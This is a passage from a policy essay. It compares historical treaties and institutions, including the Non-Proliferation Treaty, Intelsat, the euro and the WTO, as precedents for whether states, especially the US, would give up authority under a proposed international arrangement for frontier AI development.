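| Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force 1970 | Inspection, for states without nuclear weapons | The option of a nuclear deterrent | Civil technology, and restraint by rivals | Three months' notice | Nearly universal; North Korea left and built bombs |
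| Intelsat, from 1964 | Very little | Some control over one market | Satellite links and a weighted vote | A few months' notice | Lost its near-monopoly, and became a company in 2001 |
| Euro, from 1999 | Monetary policy | Interest rates, the exchange rate and emergency lending | A vote at the ECB | No procedure short of leaving the EU | 21 members; none has left |

#### How often did states trade authority for control?

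The euro is the only case in the table in which members gave up a lot of authority and received a share of control in return. Countries like the Netherlands gained a share of control over decisions that already bound them in practice. Intelsat's members gained control over how their calls crossed borders and gave up little authority. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gained some control over a danger from abroad, provided that their neighbours kept the same promise. Euratom brought its members money, research and fuel rather than control.

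That makes three of the four bargains that took effect, or one if only large surrenders of authority count.

#### How often did states give up military or economy-wide control?

Two of the four bargains involved control on that scale. About 185 states, excluding North Korea and the five recognised nuclear powers, have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most of them never had a serious weapons programme. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up warheads they had inherited from the Soviet Union, and only South Africa dismantled bombs it had built itself.

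Outside the euro, fourteen African countries share two versions of the CFA franc, and six independent Caribbean countries share the East Caribbean dollar. With the euro countries, that makes 41 states, or about one in five. The African and Caribbean currencies grew out of colonial ones, so their members did not start from national currencies as the euro countries did.

States have given up control of this kind fairly often, but seldom while they were using it to much effect. Most renounced weapons they did not have or monetary independence they could hardly exercise. Among the countries that joined the euro, Germany was the main exception. For most countries, giving up frontier training in 2026 would fit this pattern.

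Euratom and Intelsat did not restrict armed forces. The plans for atomic energy and a European army would have put weapons or soldiers under common control, but both failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does restrict armed forces, but it lets the five strongest nuclear powers keep their weapons.

#### How often did the strongest state bind itself?

Germany gave up control of its currency entirely when it gave up the mark, though it was the strongest state only within its region and had written many of its preferences into the treaty that created the euro. The US accepted partial limits at Intelsat, where it agreed to a cap of 40% of the votes and later allowed rival systems. The five nuclear powers gave up very little in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Baruch's plan would have bound the US only after everyone else had accepted controls.

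The wider record is similar. The US got conditions attached to IMF loans, which it did not expect to need itself. Krasner noted that the US would not join the International Criminal Court unless the Security Council, where it has a veto, could control which cases went ahead. In 1995 the US accepted binding rulings from the new World Trade Organization, and a number of them went against it. It later escaped the organisation's authority without leaving, by blocking the appointment of judges to its appeals body, which has had too few members to hear a case since December 2019.

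Krasner called almost all states "semi-sovereigns" in 1997 and named the US as the most obvious exception. An AI monopoly would require more of the US than of any other Western country. The founders' rule in MacAskill's plan would let four smaller countries block an American decision about the most valuable technology in the world. The closest precedent among these cases is the Intelsat treaty of 1971, but the US accepted that treaty's voting limits only for satellites that carried telephone calls and television.
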